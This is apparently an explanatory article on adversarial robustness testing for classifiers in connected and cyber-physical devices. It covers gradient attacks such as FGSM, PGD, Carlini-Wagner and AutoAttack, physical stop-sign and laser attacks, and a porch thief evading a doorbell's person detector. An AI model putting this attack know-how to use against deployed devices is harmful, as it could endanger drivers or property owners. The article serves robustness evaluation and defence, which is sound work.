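# Testing sensing and classification in connected and cyber-physical devices with adversarial attacks

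## Devices that classify what they sense, and the attacks used to test them

Adversarial testing measures how reliable a machine-learning system is by giving it inputs deliberately altered to make it fail. Researchers developed it on spam filters and image classifiers, and now apply it to cars, cameras, voice assistants, radios, factory controllers and network monitors. These connected devices sense or measure something and exchange data over a network, and together they form the Internet of Things. Engineers call a system cyber-physical when its software also acts on the physical world, as in a car or a water plant.

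Each such device uses a classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories. A classifier can do very well on ordinary inputs and still fail on slightly altered ones. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), an important step came in 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to compute such alterations for neural networks. Much of the evidence since then comes from image files on a computer. Its relevance to a device in use depends on what happens to a reading as it passes through the device.

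### From a stop sign to the brakes

As a car approaches a stop sign, light reflects off the sign, including any dirt, shadow or sticker on it, and passes through a camera lens onto an image sensor. The sensor turns the light into voltages, and a converter turns the voltages into numbers, one set for each pixel. Software then prepares the image, for instance by resizing it to the dimensions expected by the object detector, a neural network that locates and labels things in an image. If the detector works correctly, it outputs a box around the sign, the label "stop sign" and a confidence score.

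The detector repeats this for each frame, and a single frame has little effect on what the car does. A tracker links the detections over time, so the car keeps a sign in its record of the road even if the sign is missing from a few frames. A planner uses the tracked sign to choose a stopping point, and a controller converts the plan into braking. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) built such a chain for testing, with a standard tracker, a planner from the Baidu Apollo driving software and a speed controller from the OpenPilot driver-assistance system. They also modelled the car, because its stopping distance determines which frames matter.

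Many production cars differ from this description because they only show the driver a sign symbol and leave the braking to the human. Some also remember signs for longer than a tracker would. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, showed a sign to four production models while they were stationary, for as little as one second, then hid it, waited up to a minute and drove past the spot. Three of the four still had the sign in memory, and cleared it only after the car had passed the place where it had stood. Only two of the models could read stop signs, and one of those two kept them in memory this way.

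Other devices have the same chain with different parts. In a voice assistant, a microphone picks up sound, software samples and filters it, a speech model turns it into words, and the device matches the words to a command such as unlocking a door. A network monitor reduces data packets to features such as packet counts and flow duration, labels the traffic harmless or malicious, and raises an alarm or blocks the connection. In a water plant, a level sensor sends readings over a network, a model checks them for anomalies, and a controller opens a valve or stops a pump.

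The classifier need not sit next to the sensor. *A Holistic Review of Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks in IoT Networks* divides the Internet of Things into a sensing layer, a network layer, a processing layer and an application layer, and places the data analysis in the processing layer, which a reading reaches only after travelling over the network. That gives an attacker several places to interfere. One can put a sticker on the sign. One can shine a laser into the camera, which is a case of signal injection: sending light, sound or electromagnetic energy into a sensor so that it reports a false measurement. Or one can alter the data in transit. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of 53 papers on attacks and defences in automated driving, found that 63.0% of the attacks changed something in the driving environment, 27.8% exploited the sensor, and 11.1% needed access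 to the software or its development. (A few used more than one route.)

### What an attack may do

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a model gives a wrong output. An attacker can make such a change without using mathematics. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which researchers examined 4,600 web-page samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than computing the changes.

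An evasion attack feeds an altered input to a model that has already been trained. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data, or with the model during training, so that the device ships with the fault. From here on, we discuss only evasion.

A test of evasion needs a threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed to want, know and be able to change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that without one, a claim of robustness is usually either impossible or trivial to refute. For example, if a test set no limits on the attacker, the attacker could cut down the stop sign, and every classifier would fail.

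A targeted attack must make the device produce a specific wrong output, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit of 45, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output. Researchers who study object detectors also distinguish hiding attacks, which make the detector miss a real object, from appearing attacks, which make it detect an object that is not there.

The perturbation set is the set of changes to an input that a test allows the attacker to make. Image research usually sets a small numerical limit, for example that no pixel value may change by more than ε. In a sticker attack, the pixels inside the sticker may take any printable colour, and all the others must stay the same. Devices that handle other kinds of data need different rules. Wang, Ko and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evasion Attack and Defense on Machine Learning Models in Cyber-Physical Systems* that someone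 disguising malicious traffic can alter the number of acknowledgement packets or the flow rate, but not the protocol type, because the attack would no longer work. In their industrial example, a forged level reading for a tank of sulfuric acid has to stay below the tank's capacity.

Carlini and colleagues concede that attacks limited to small pixel changes do not match real threats very well, but they hold that a model which fails on them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. This inference is less reliable for a device that senses through a camera, because the changes a physical attacker can make only partly overlap with the small pixel changes used in testing. A person at the roadside cannot set individual pixels or use a pattern too faint for the camera to record, but can use large, conspicuous stickers that the small-change set excludes. Shen and colleagues treat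 this mismatch between what an attacker can do in the world and what reaches the model as one of the two basic gaps in the field (the other is between the model's error and the vehicle's behaviour).

Attacks also differ in whether the attacker knows the model's internals (white-box) or not (black-box). Black-box attackers usually either query the target repeatedly and adjust the input based on its outputs, or build the attack on a surrogate model, a stand-in they can access. Using the result on the real target is called a transfer attack. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested production cars with transfer attacks because the manufacturers keep the software closed and no effective general method exists for reconstructing it.

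Researchers disagree about which kind of test to prefer. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box tests. They argue that designers should not count on an algorithm staying secret, and that a model that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands an uninformed one, while the reverse does not hold. Wang, Ko and colleagues left white-box attacks out of their review of research on attacks against cyber-physical systems because they consider such attacks less feasible in practice, though they included them in their review of defences. Both positions are defensible. White-box tests are better for finding out whether a weakness exists, but only black-box tests can begin to show whether an outsider could reach it.

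### What success and failure each show

Suppose that f is the classifier, x an input with correct label y, and S(x) the perturbation set around x. Ordinary accuracy is the share of test inputs for which f(x) = y. Worst-case accuracy is stricter:

the share of test inputs for which f(x′) = y for *every* x′ in S(x).

Usually nobody can compute this exactly, because S(x) holds too many candidates to try. An attack searches S(x) for a counterexample, and robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under that stated attack. If a model classifies 950 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack finds counterexamples for 600 of those, 350 remain and robust accuracy is 35%. The true worst-case figure cannot be higher than 35%, because the attack has already found those 600 counterexamples, and it may well be lower, because the search may have missed some.

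A single successful attack proves that a failure exists within the perturbation set, but not that the failure will ever occur by accident or that anyone could cause it outside the test conditions. A failed attack proves only that this attack did not find a failure. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because a defender would have to show that no attack works, which no number of failed attempts can prove. Some attacks fail for reasons that have little to do with the model's strength. For example, a defence may disrupt the signal that guides the search while leaving the weak points in place. Evaluators therefore want adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the defence under test. A failed transfer attack is even weaker evidence of robustness, because the surrogate's weak points may differ from the target's.

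Average accuracy is no substitute for adversarial search, because it measures only how the model performs on inputs like those collected for the test set. Adding random noise extends the test a little, but it samples the perturbation set blindly and finds failures only by chance. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. Random testing is therefore very unlikely to distinguish that system from one that never fails, whereas an attacker can search for the failing input directly.

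The same paper also makes the reverse argument, that a powerful adversary's failure to break a system is strong evidence that no unforeseen randomness will break it. This seems right for the perturbations the adversary was allowed to use. But fog, low sun and a bent signpost all change an image by far more than a small per-pixel limit, so withstanding every attack within such a limit is no evidence that a model can handle them.

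### Where the test takes place, and what counts as success

A digital test uses altered data files. A physical test uses real objects or signals under controlled conditions, and a field test uses a complete device in the conditions of its use. Some studies do not fit just one of these categories. Wang, Luo and colleagues printed full-size altered stop signs, filmed them along a road from 45 metres down to 4 metres with a phone, and ran the video through object detectors. This was a physical test of the detectors, but they then fed the measured detection rates into a simulated car. Wang, Xie and colleagues went well beyond laboratory conditions by testing whole production cars, but they did so on a rooftop car park, on sunny afternoons, at 5 miles per hour, which is still some way short of ordinary driving.

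The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal, and it is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as an attempt. In the stop-sign study by Wang, Luo and colleagues, the most effective attack had a success rate of 71.2%, which is the detector's miss rate averaged over nine distance bands. The same average for an untouched sign, calculated from the detection rates in their table, is about 66%, because this detector found no clean stop sign beyond 20 metres. By this calculation, the attack added about five percentage points to the miss rate.

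Both of these figures measure model-level success, meaning a wrong output from the classifier. System-level success is a wrong display, decision or action by the whole device, and its rate can be very different. When Wang, Luo and colleagues ran their simulated car ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, none of the five combinations of attack and detector made it run the stop sign. Another attack in the set had a model-level success rate of 53.1%, but the detector still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames at distances between 15 and 20 metres. A car at 30 miles per hour needs around 15 metres to stop, so the tracker had the sign before the car needed to brake.

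The kind of memory found in production cars further widens the difference between hiding and appearing attacks. Suppose an attack works in half of the frames as a car approaches. A hiding attack then fails completely at the system level, because one correct detection stores the sign in memory and later misses don't erase it. An appearing attack with the same 50% success rate succeeds completely, because one false detection is also enough to store a sign.

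*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) likewise concludes that the effect of a model-level attack on a vehicle depends on how the error propagates through the rest of the system. But Shen and colleagues found that only about a quarter of the work in their survey included any system-level evaluation, on a real vehicle or in simulation. The share was 7.4% for camera-based object detection, the most studied component.

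## How an attack produces a robustness figure

A robust accuracy is only as informative as the search behind it, and the standard searches on image classifiers run the machinery of training in reverse. A classifier first computes one raw score, or logit, for each category, and then converts the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1. For an input x with correct label y, the usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss:

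L(x, y) = −log p_y

The loss is close to zero when the model gives the correct label a probability near 1, and it grows as that probability falls. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights. An attack leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the attacker's problem as

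maximise L(x + δ, y) over every change δ in the perturbation set.

Both jobs rely on gradients. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇L, gives the rate at which the loss rises for each input value as that value increases. Anyone with white-box access can compute it with one forward and one backward pass through the network.

### Three ways to search

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, takes a single step:

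x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel moves by the full allowance ε in whichever direction raises the loss. In a targeted attack, the tester computes the loss for the desired wrong label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

A linear model shows how such small changes add up. Suppose a model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Changing every input by ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, raises the score by ε × m × n, where m is the mean absolute weight. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. With a mean absolute weight of 0.01 and a limit of 8/255 per input (eight of the 255 brightness steps), the score rises by 8/255 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. If the score was less than 0.96 below the decision threshold, the label changes. Random noise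 of the same size has much less effect because most of it cancels out. If all the weights have the same magnitude and each input moves up or down at random, the typical shift is about 0.017, roughly 55 times smaller.

On a linear classifier, the method finds the exact worst change in the set. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε set at 0.25, the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. On a deep network, the method only approximates the worst change, but at the same ε it still made one network misclassify 89.4% of the images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

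Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges this explanation, reporting that an image and its fast-gradient counterpart lie on different linear pieces of the network's function, and that the function bends more often in the attack direction than in a random one. But in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner found that the target label's logit rose almost linearly along the line from an image to an adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings could be right, since a line with many slight bends can still be nearly straight. A tester who uses a single-step attack may therefore miss failures that several steps would find.

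Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore repeats the step, with a smaller step size α and a fresh gradient each time:

x_(k+1) = Π[ x_k + α · sign(∇L(x_k, y)) ]

Π is the projection. If a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, Π moves it back to that limit. The method is called "descent" because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative. A common setting is 20 steps of 2/255 with ε = 8/255, which lets a pixel cross its whole permitted range more than twice.

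The search can get stuck at a local maximum, where every small further change lowers the loss even though an input elsewhere would give a higher loss. To find out how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses were tightly clustered, without outliers, and the researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This has not held for many other people's models, but it has held up fairly well for their own model on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They reported a robust accuracy of about 46%, and a stronger set of attacks later lowered it to 44%.

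The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem around. Instead of fixing a limit and maximising the loss, it looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen label t:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( largest other logit − z_t , −κ )

The function f reaches zero when the logit for t equals the highest of the other logits. Setting κ above zero requires the logit for t to exceed the others by a margin, so the model gives the wrong label with more confidence. The constant c balances the two terms, and a change of variables using the tanh function keeps every pixel within the valid brightness range. A tester can turn the result into a robust accuracy by counting the correctly classified images for which the smallest change found is larger than ε.

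This procedure is slow. Carlini and Wagner try 20 values of c and run 10,000 gradient steps for each, or 200,000 steps per image and target label, compared with 20 for PGD in the setting above. However, they found that the optimiser reaches 95% of the optimum within 1,000 steps in 92% of cases, so a tester could save much of the run time by accepting a less thorough search.

### How weak attacks overstate robustness

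Defensive distillation, an early defence, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded against it on every image. A companion paper, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), explains that distillation makes the logits very large, which stops the usual attacks from working. Carlini and Wagner scaled the logits back down and made two other minor changes to a standard attack, which then produced the chosen wrong label on 96.4% of MNIST images.

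Large logits have this effect because the cross-entropy gradient is a weighted sum of the logits' gradients, with weight p_y − 1 for the correct class and p_i for each other class. If p_y is within rounding error of 1, all the weights are zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Dividing every logit by the same constant doesn't change the model's decisions. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, did this with a CIFAR-10 model whose gradients were almost all zero, and PGD became much more effective. In their full evaluation, the same model's robust accuracy was 79.67% under an attack on the cross-entropy loss and 40.22% under a broader set of attacks.

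*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) traces gradient masking, also called gradient obfuscation, to three causes: operations that have no usable derivative, randomness at test time, and very deep computations in which gradients vanish or explode. The paper examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking.

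One warning sign of gradient masking is a black-box attack that beats a white-box one, as *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) points out, since an attacker with more information should not do worse. In Croce and Hein's results, a CIFAR-10 model with 93.52% clean accuracy kept 89.48% under a white-box attack on the cross-entropy loss, but only 35.82% under a black-box attack that doesn't use the gradient. A white-box attack with a different loss function reduced its accuracy to 0.00%. The absence of such signs is weaker evidence. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticise treating five common symptoms as a sufficient test, because some cases of masking don't show them.

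Poor settings can also make an attack weak. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size, the loss usually levels off after a few iterations, so a large number of steps is weak evidence that an attack is strong. Across 43 models, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss, and 48.53% under a version that adjusts its own step size and uses a better loss function. The same models therefore appeared about six points more robust because of the tester's choices.

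The remaining problem is that some attacks ignore how the defence works. Some defences add randomness, so the same image can get different outputs on different runs, and a gradient from a single run is mostly noise. An adaptive tester averages the gradient over many runs. Croce and Hein averaged over 20 for most of the randomised defences in their study. In most cases the robustness figure fell sharply, including one drop from a published 52.8% to 26.3%. Testers have made similar mistakes with newer defences. *Auto-ART* (2026), which combines a literature review with a testing tool, describes work on diffusion-based purification, in which a generative model cleans each input before classification. Researchers had run the random cleaning process only once per input and computed its gradients incorrectly, and both errors made the defence look stronger than it was.

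### AutoAttack and the rules for evaluation

The guidelines that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019 address these problems. According to the summary in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), they call for adaptive attacks, several kinds of attack, and checks that each attack has converged. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the guidelines sometimes got inflated results. They attributed this to the lack of a procedure that works without retuning for each new defence, and built AutoAttack to provide one.

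AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size as they run. They start with a step of 2ε and halve it at set checkpoints if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or if the best result has stalled. After halving the step, they continue from the best point so far. One of the two uses the cross-entropy loss. The other targets nine wrong classes in turn and uses a ratio of differences between logits, which stays the same when a model multiplies all its logits by a constant. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label, as Carlini and Wagner's attack does. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries per image. It needs only the model's output scores, so masked gradients do not hinder it.

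An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, because one attack can miss adversarial examples that another finds. On one CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein tested, FAB found no adversarial examples, so accuracy stayed at the clean figure of 79.28%. The cross-entropy attack reduced accuracy to 39.99%, Square Attack to 20.44%, and all four together to 18.50%. The model's published robust accuracy was 52.4%. Of the 49 non-random models they tested, 48 had lower robust accuracy than published, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points and 8 by more than thirty.

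Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a "minimal test", not as the strongest possible attack. That seems right, because a fixed set of attacks cannot adapt to defences devised after the set was chosen. Each result also holds only for one perturbation limit. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack results for several fast training methods on CIFAR-10. One of them, R-FGSM, scored 43.17% at a limit of 8/255, about the same as the other methods, but 0.00% at 12/255, where another method scored 30.32%.

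AutoAttack is still widely used. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) calls it the standard tool of RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models. RobustBench also lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), so the listed figure can come from an adaptive attack that outperforms AutoAttack.

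Newer projects build on it or check its parts. The 2022 paper replaced the hand-picked set of attacks with an automatic selection. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) presents AttackBench, which ranks existing implementations of gradient attacks under equal conditions, because unverified code and unequal computing budgets had made earlier comparisons unreliable. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) proposes ensembles of attacks that look for the smallest change. Robustness evaluations remain particularly sensitive to attack settings and implementation details, according to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026).

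### AI-GAN and the case for speed

All these attacks start a new search for every image. In *Towards Efficiently Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in IoT Systems*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2021) argue that this makes them impractical for testing the Internet of Things, where efficiency is "just as important as attack ability". Their alternative, AI-GAN, trains a neural network to produce the perturbations. Most of the searching then happens during training, and each later attack takes one forward pass.

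The idea came from AdvGAN, introduced in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018). A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other: a generator that produces images and a discriminator that learns to distinguish them from real ones. AdvGAN's generator takes a clean image and outputs a perturbation. It is trained to make the target model give the chosen wrong label, to keep the perturbation small and to make the discriminator classify the altered image as real. Once trained, the generator no longer needs access to the target model, which is an advantage over PGD in addition to speed. Its main limitation is that each generator can target only one label, so targeting ten classes requires ten generators.

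AI-GAN removes this limitation by giving the generator the target label as a second input. It also changes the discriminator, which now has two jobs. One is still to distinguish clean images from altered ones. The other is to assign altered images their correct labels. To make it good at the second job, Bai and colleagues add a built-in attacker, a seven-step PGD attack that supplies the discriminator with further adversarial examples during training. The generator's objective has three parts:

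maximise log P_target(t | x′) + log P_D(t | x′) − L_S

The first term rewards the generator when the target model gives altered image x′ the label t. The second rewards it when the discriminator's classifier does the same, and the third penalises the generator when the discriminator can tell clean images from altered ones. Bai and colleagues reason that a discriminator hardened by PGD is more difficult to fool and so pushes the generator towards stronger attacks. They also expect such a discriminator to make training more stable.

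The table shows their run times and results on CIFAR-10. Each attempt pairs one image with one target label and succeeds only if the model outputs that label. Where a cell holds two figures separated by a slash, the first is for ResNet32 and the second is for WRN34, a larger network. The last column gives the range over three defences on each network.

| Attack | Time for 1,000 attacks | White-box success | Black-box success | Success on defended models |
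|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 0.06 s | not reported | 20.86% / 14.52% | 0.10–10.09% |
| Carlini-Wagner | over 3 hours | not reported | 10.01% / 10.07% | 0.00–12.93% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.7 s | not reported | 21.05% / 14.78% | 8.09–11.41% |
| AdvGAN | under 0.01 s | 99.30% / 94.70% | 81.80% / 78.50% | 8.96–10.19% |
| AI-GAN | under 0.01 s | 95.39% / 95.84% | 79.65% / 75.94% | 9.57–12.48% |

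AI-GAN's success rates on two MNIST models were 99.14% and 98.50% in the white-box test, and 96.04% and 94.95% in the black-box test. On larger problems, its average white-box rates were about 90% and 88% on two CIFAR-100 models (100 classes) and 92.9% on a 50-class selection from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

### Does the evidence support the claim?

The run times cover only the use of the generator, not its training. Xiao and colleagues had acknowledged in 2018 that AdvGAN needs extra time for training, but Bai and colleagues give no training time. This hardly matters in the comparison with the Carlini-Wagner attack, because a generator that takes an hour to train would make up that time within the first thousand attacks. AI-GAN saves only about 0.7 seconds per thousand attacks over PGD, however, so training time matters a lot in that comparison, and making up an hour of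 it would take roughly five million attacks. At the reported speed, PGD would attack all 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set, with all nine wrong labels, in about a minute.

AI-GAN's training includes more PGD steps than such a test would need for one label per image. A single pass over the 50,000 training images, with seven attack steps each, takes 350,000 steps, while a 20-step attack on the 10,000 test images takes 200,000. The computation per step differs, because the built-in attacker works on the discriminator and not on the target model. A manufacturer that changes its model would probably have to repeat at least part of the training, since the generator was trained to fool the old model.

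The times for the fast gradient sign method, the Carlini-Wagner attack and AdvGAN are the same as those in the 2018 AdvGAN paper, so the five times may not all come from the same machine. The AdvGAN success rates on CIFAR-10 also match that paper, but apparently with the two networks swapped. Xiao and colleagues report a black-box rate of 78.5% for the ResNet and 81.8% for the wider network, while Bai and colleagues list them the other way round. If the 2018 order is correct, AI-GAN did slightly better than AdvGAN on one network and clearly worse on the other.

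The white-box results have a more basic gap, because Bai and colleagues compare AI-GAN there with AdvGAN but not with PGD or Carlini-Wagner. The 95% success rate is against undefended models, and Carlini and Wagner had already reported 100% for their own attack on undefended models in similar benchmarks. So the paper has no direct evidence that AI-GAN matches the slower attacks in the white-box setting, where they are strongest.

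In the black-box test, AI-GAN has a very large lead over PGD, but much of it may come from better access to the target. AI-GAN trains alongside a surrogate model that learns to imitate the target's outputs and keeps learning from its responses to the generator's latest images. Bai and colleagues describe this procedure only for AI-GAN. In Xiao and colleagues' 2018 paper, AdvGAN's success rates on the two CIFAR-10 networks were 10.3% and 13.3% when the surrogate was trained once and left fixed, and 78.5% and 81.8% when it was continually updated. The rates with the fixed surrogate are no better than PGD's in Bai and colleagues' table.

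### Rates near ten per cent

The results on defended models need the most caution. All three defences were forms of adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. Bai and colleagues state that the attackers did not know about the defences and used the undefended models as their targets. These were therefore transfer attacks from an undefended model to a defended one, not adaptive attacks, although the paper's table labels the setting white-box.

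The success rates on CIFAR-10 are also close to what chance could produce. If the perturbations had no effect and the tester drew each target label at random from all ten classes, the model's ordinary answer would match the target 10% of the time, regardless of the model's accuracy. If the tester instead drew only from the nine wrong classes, a match would require the model to misclassify the image as the target class. The expected rate would then be (1 − accuracy)/9, or about 1.4% for a model with 87% accuracy.

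Bai and colleagues do not say which rule they used in testing. Their text excludes the correct class during training, but their printed algorithm draws from all the classes. The black-box test probably used all ten, because the Carlini-Wagner attack scored between 10.01% and 10.32% on four different models. Two of these were MNIST models, which typically classify about 99% of digits correctly, so an ineffective attack on them would score about 0.1% under the nine-class rule.

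If all ten classes could be targets, four of AI-GAN's six success rates on defended CIFAR-10 models (9.57%, 9.85%, 9.91% and 10.17%) are indistinguishable from chance, since the standard error with 10,000 test images would be about 0.3 percentage points. The other two, 11.32% and 12.48%, would be slightly above chance. But the Carlini-Wagner attack scored 0.00% and 0.02% against one defence, where a harmless perturbation should have scored 10%, so the table may mix two rules. Under the nine-class rule, AI-GAN's rates would be well above chance, but it would still fail about nine times in ten. Neither reading supports the paper's conclusion that AI-GAN is a good tester for defended systems.

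When run directly against Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, AutoAttack found adversarial examples for about half of the images that the model had classified correctly, at the same limit of 8/255. The comparison is inexact because AutoAttack accepts any wrong label and the models differ, but it does show that an attack prepared on an undefended model can miss many of the adversarial examples that exist for a defended one.

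The fault lies in the test and not necessarily in learned attacks, since a generator trained against the right target can evidently come close to a strong search-based attack. Xiao and colleagues also applied AdvGAN to a defended MNIST model that Mądry's group had released as a public challenge, this time with access to that model. AdvGAN reduced the model's accuracy to 88.93%, while the PGD attack in the same table reduced it to 93.66%. AutoAttack later reduced the accuracy of an MNIST model from the same group to 88.50%.

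Bai and colleagues ran every test on digital images from standard benchmarks, not on a device. The tests involved no camera, network or action that depended on the output, although one of the diagrams shows a stop sign that becomes "slow" after the attack. *AI-GAN* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, reports the same run times and the same results on defended models, but presents them as findings about image classifiers in general. The later version added black-box tests, ImageNet images and the argument about the Internet of Things. Whether a device test needs this speed depends on what the attacker can do and when, which cannot be determined from run times on benchmark images.

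Later researchers have pursued both learned attacks and faster evaluation. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) gives learned attacks a theoretical basis by describing an ideal attack and studying how a neural network could approximate it. The ideal attack climbs the loss continuously within the permitted set, with a small push away from points where the climb would stall. The automatically selected ensembles of 2022 are designed for high success with few iterations. *Auto-ART* describes RDI, a measure that estimates robustness from how well the model separates the classes internally. RDI needs no attack and runs about 30 times faster than PGD, so it could help a manufacturer screen many versions of a model. However, it doesn't produce an adversarial example, so it cannot prove that a particular failure exists.

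## Which attack properties make a test fair to a deployed device

A tester may attack a device's classifier to find out whether any failure exists within the perturbation set, or whether a plausible attacker could cause one in the device as its owner uses it. A test that is fair for one purpose can be badly unfair for the other.

If the tester only wants to know whether an adversarial input exists, any search method is acceptable, including gradients, millions of queries or a week of computing for one image. If the tester wants to judge the danger from a plausible attacker, the test has to match that attacker's means, because it will overstate the danger if it uses methods the attacker lacks and understate it if it omits methods the attacker has.

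Carlini and colleagues accept that the right evaluation method depends on the study's purpose. They expect a study aimed at protecting one spam filter from outsiders to need a very different evaluation from a study of the worst-case robustness of a self-driving car's vision. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, adds that success rates are not directly comparable when the threat models or attacker goals differ.

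Suppose a doorbell camera wakes when something moves on the porch, runs a person detector on ten frames per second, and alerts the owner's phone as soon as it finds a person in one frame. Anyone can buy the same model. A thief who wants to take a parcel from the porch without triggering the alert needs a hiding attack.

### What the attacker knows, asks and computes

Researchers usually describe the attacker's knowledge as white-box or black-box, but they don't agree on what these terms mean. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 88 papers from four leading security conferences and found one "white-box" attacker who knew the training data, another who did not, and a "grey-box" attacker who knew just as much as the second. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 94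 attacks, uses "grey-box" for transfer attacks, while *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) uses it for an attacker who may know the architecture or the interfaces.

Apruzzese and colleagues propose that testers drop these terms and state whether the attacker has perfect, limited or zero knowledge of each component of the system. A thief who has a copy of the doorbell's detector, but doesn't know how the software crops and resizes each frame before detection, has only limited knowledge of the device. A tester who feeds altered pixels straight into the detector bypasses the cropping and resizing, and will probably overstate the danger.

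A test can also err by assuming that the attacker knows too little. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) calls white-box attacks unrealistic against most real systems, because owners guard the model's parameters closely. This is doubtful for products that people can take home. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which 41% of the mobile apps with machine-learning models did not protect the models at all. A doorbell that runs its detector on board may be more like those apps than like a model on a company's server.

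The number of queries is hard to interpret unless the tester also says what the attacker sees in return, which may be all the scores, only a label, or nothing. *Adversarial Machine Learning: A 20-Year Survey* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni et al., 2026) advises researchers to disclose query and computing budgets in black-box tests and to compare models under equal budgets. Some systems return almost nothing, and Apruzzese and colleagues call a system "invisible" if ordinary users may not be able to tell whether, when or why it reacted. Network monitors are often invisible in this sense, and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that their designers do not intend outsiders to query them.

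Even when attackers can see a system's response, it can be hard for them to use. At Facebook, spam must get past four layers of checks, the first of which looks for automation and so stops rapid repeated queries. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and may get different responses to the same input.

A thief on the porch cannot see the doorbell's output, because the alert goes to the owner. But a thief who buys the same model receives the alerts and can make as many attempts as time allows. Square Attack's 5,000 queries per image would take about 83 hours at one staged visit per minute, and the attack needs scores that the phone does not show. A test that allows unlimited queries with scores therefore overstates what this thief can do, while a test that allows no queries ignores the thief's ability to practise on a purchased copy.

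Query counts are also a poor measure of effort. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 competition in which contestants altered ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors. Four teams got every page past every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winning team of two made the fewest queries but finished on day 42, while the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. The fourth team's queries were automated and probably took little human work. The winners waited to see how their rivals did, so the 42 days overstate their effort, but their low query count depended on extensive expertise in web-page code.

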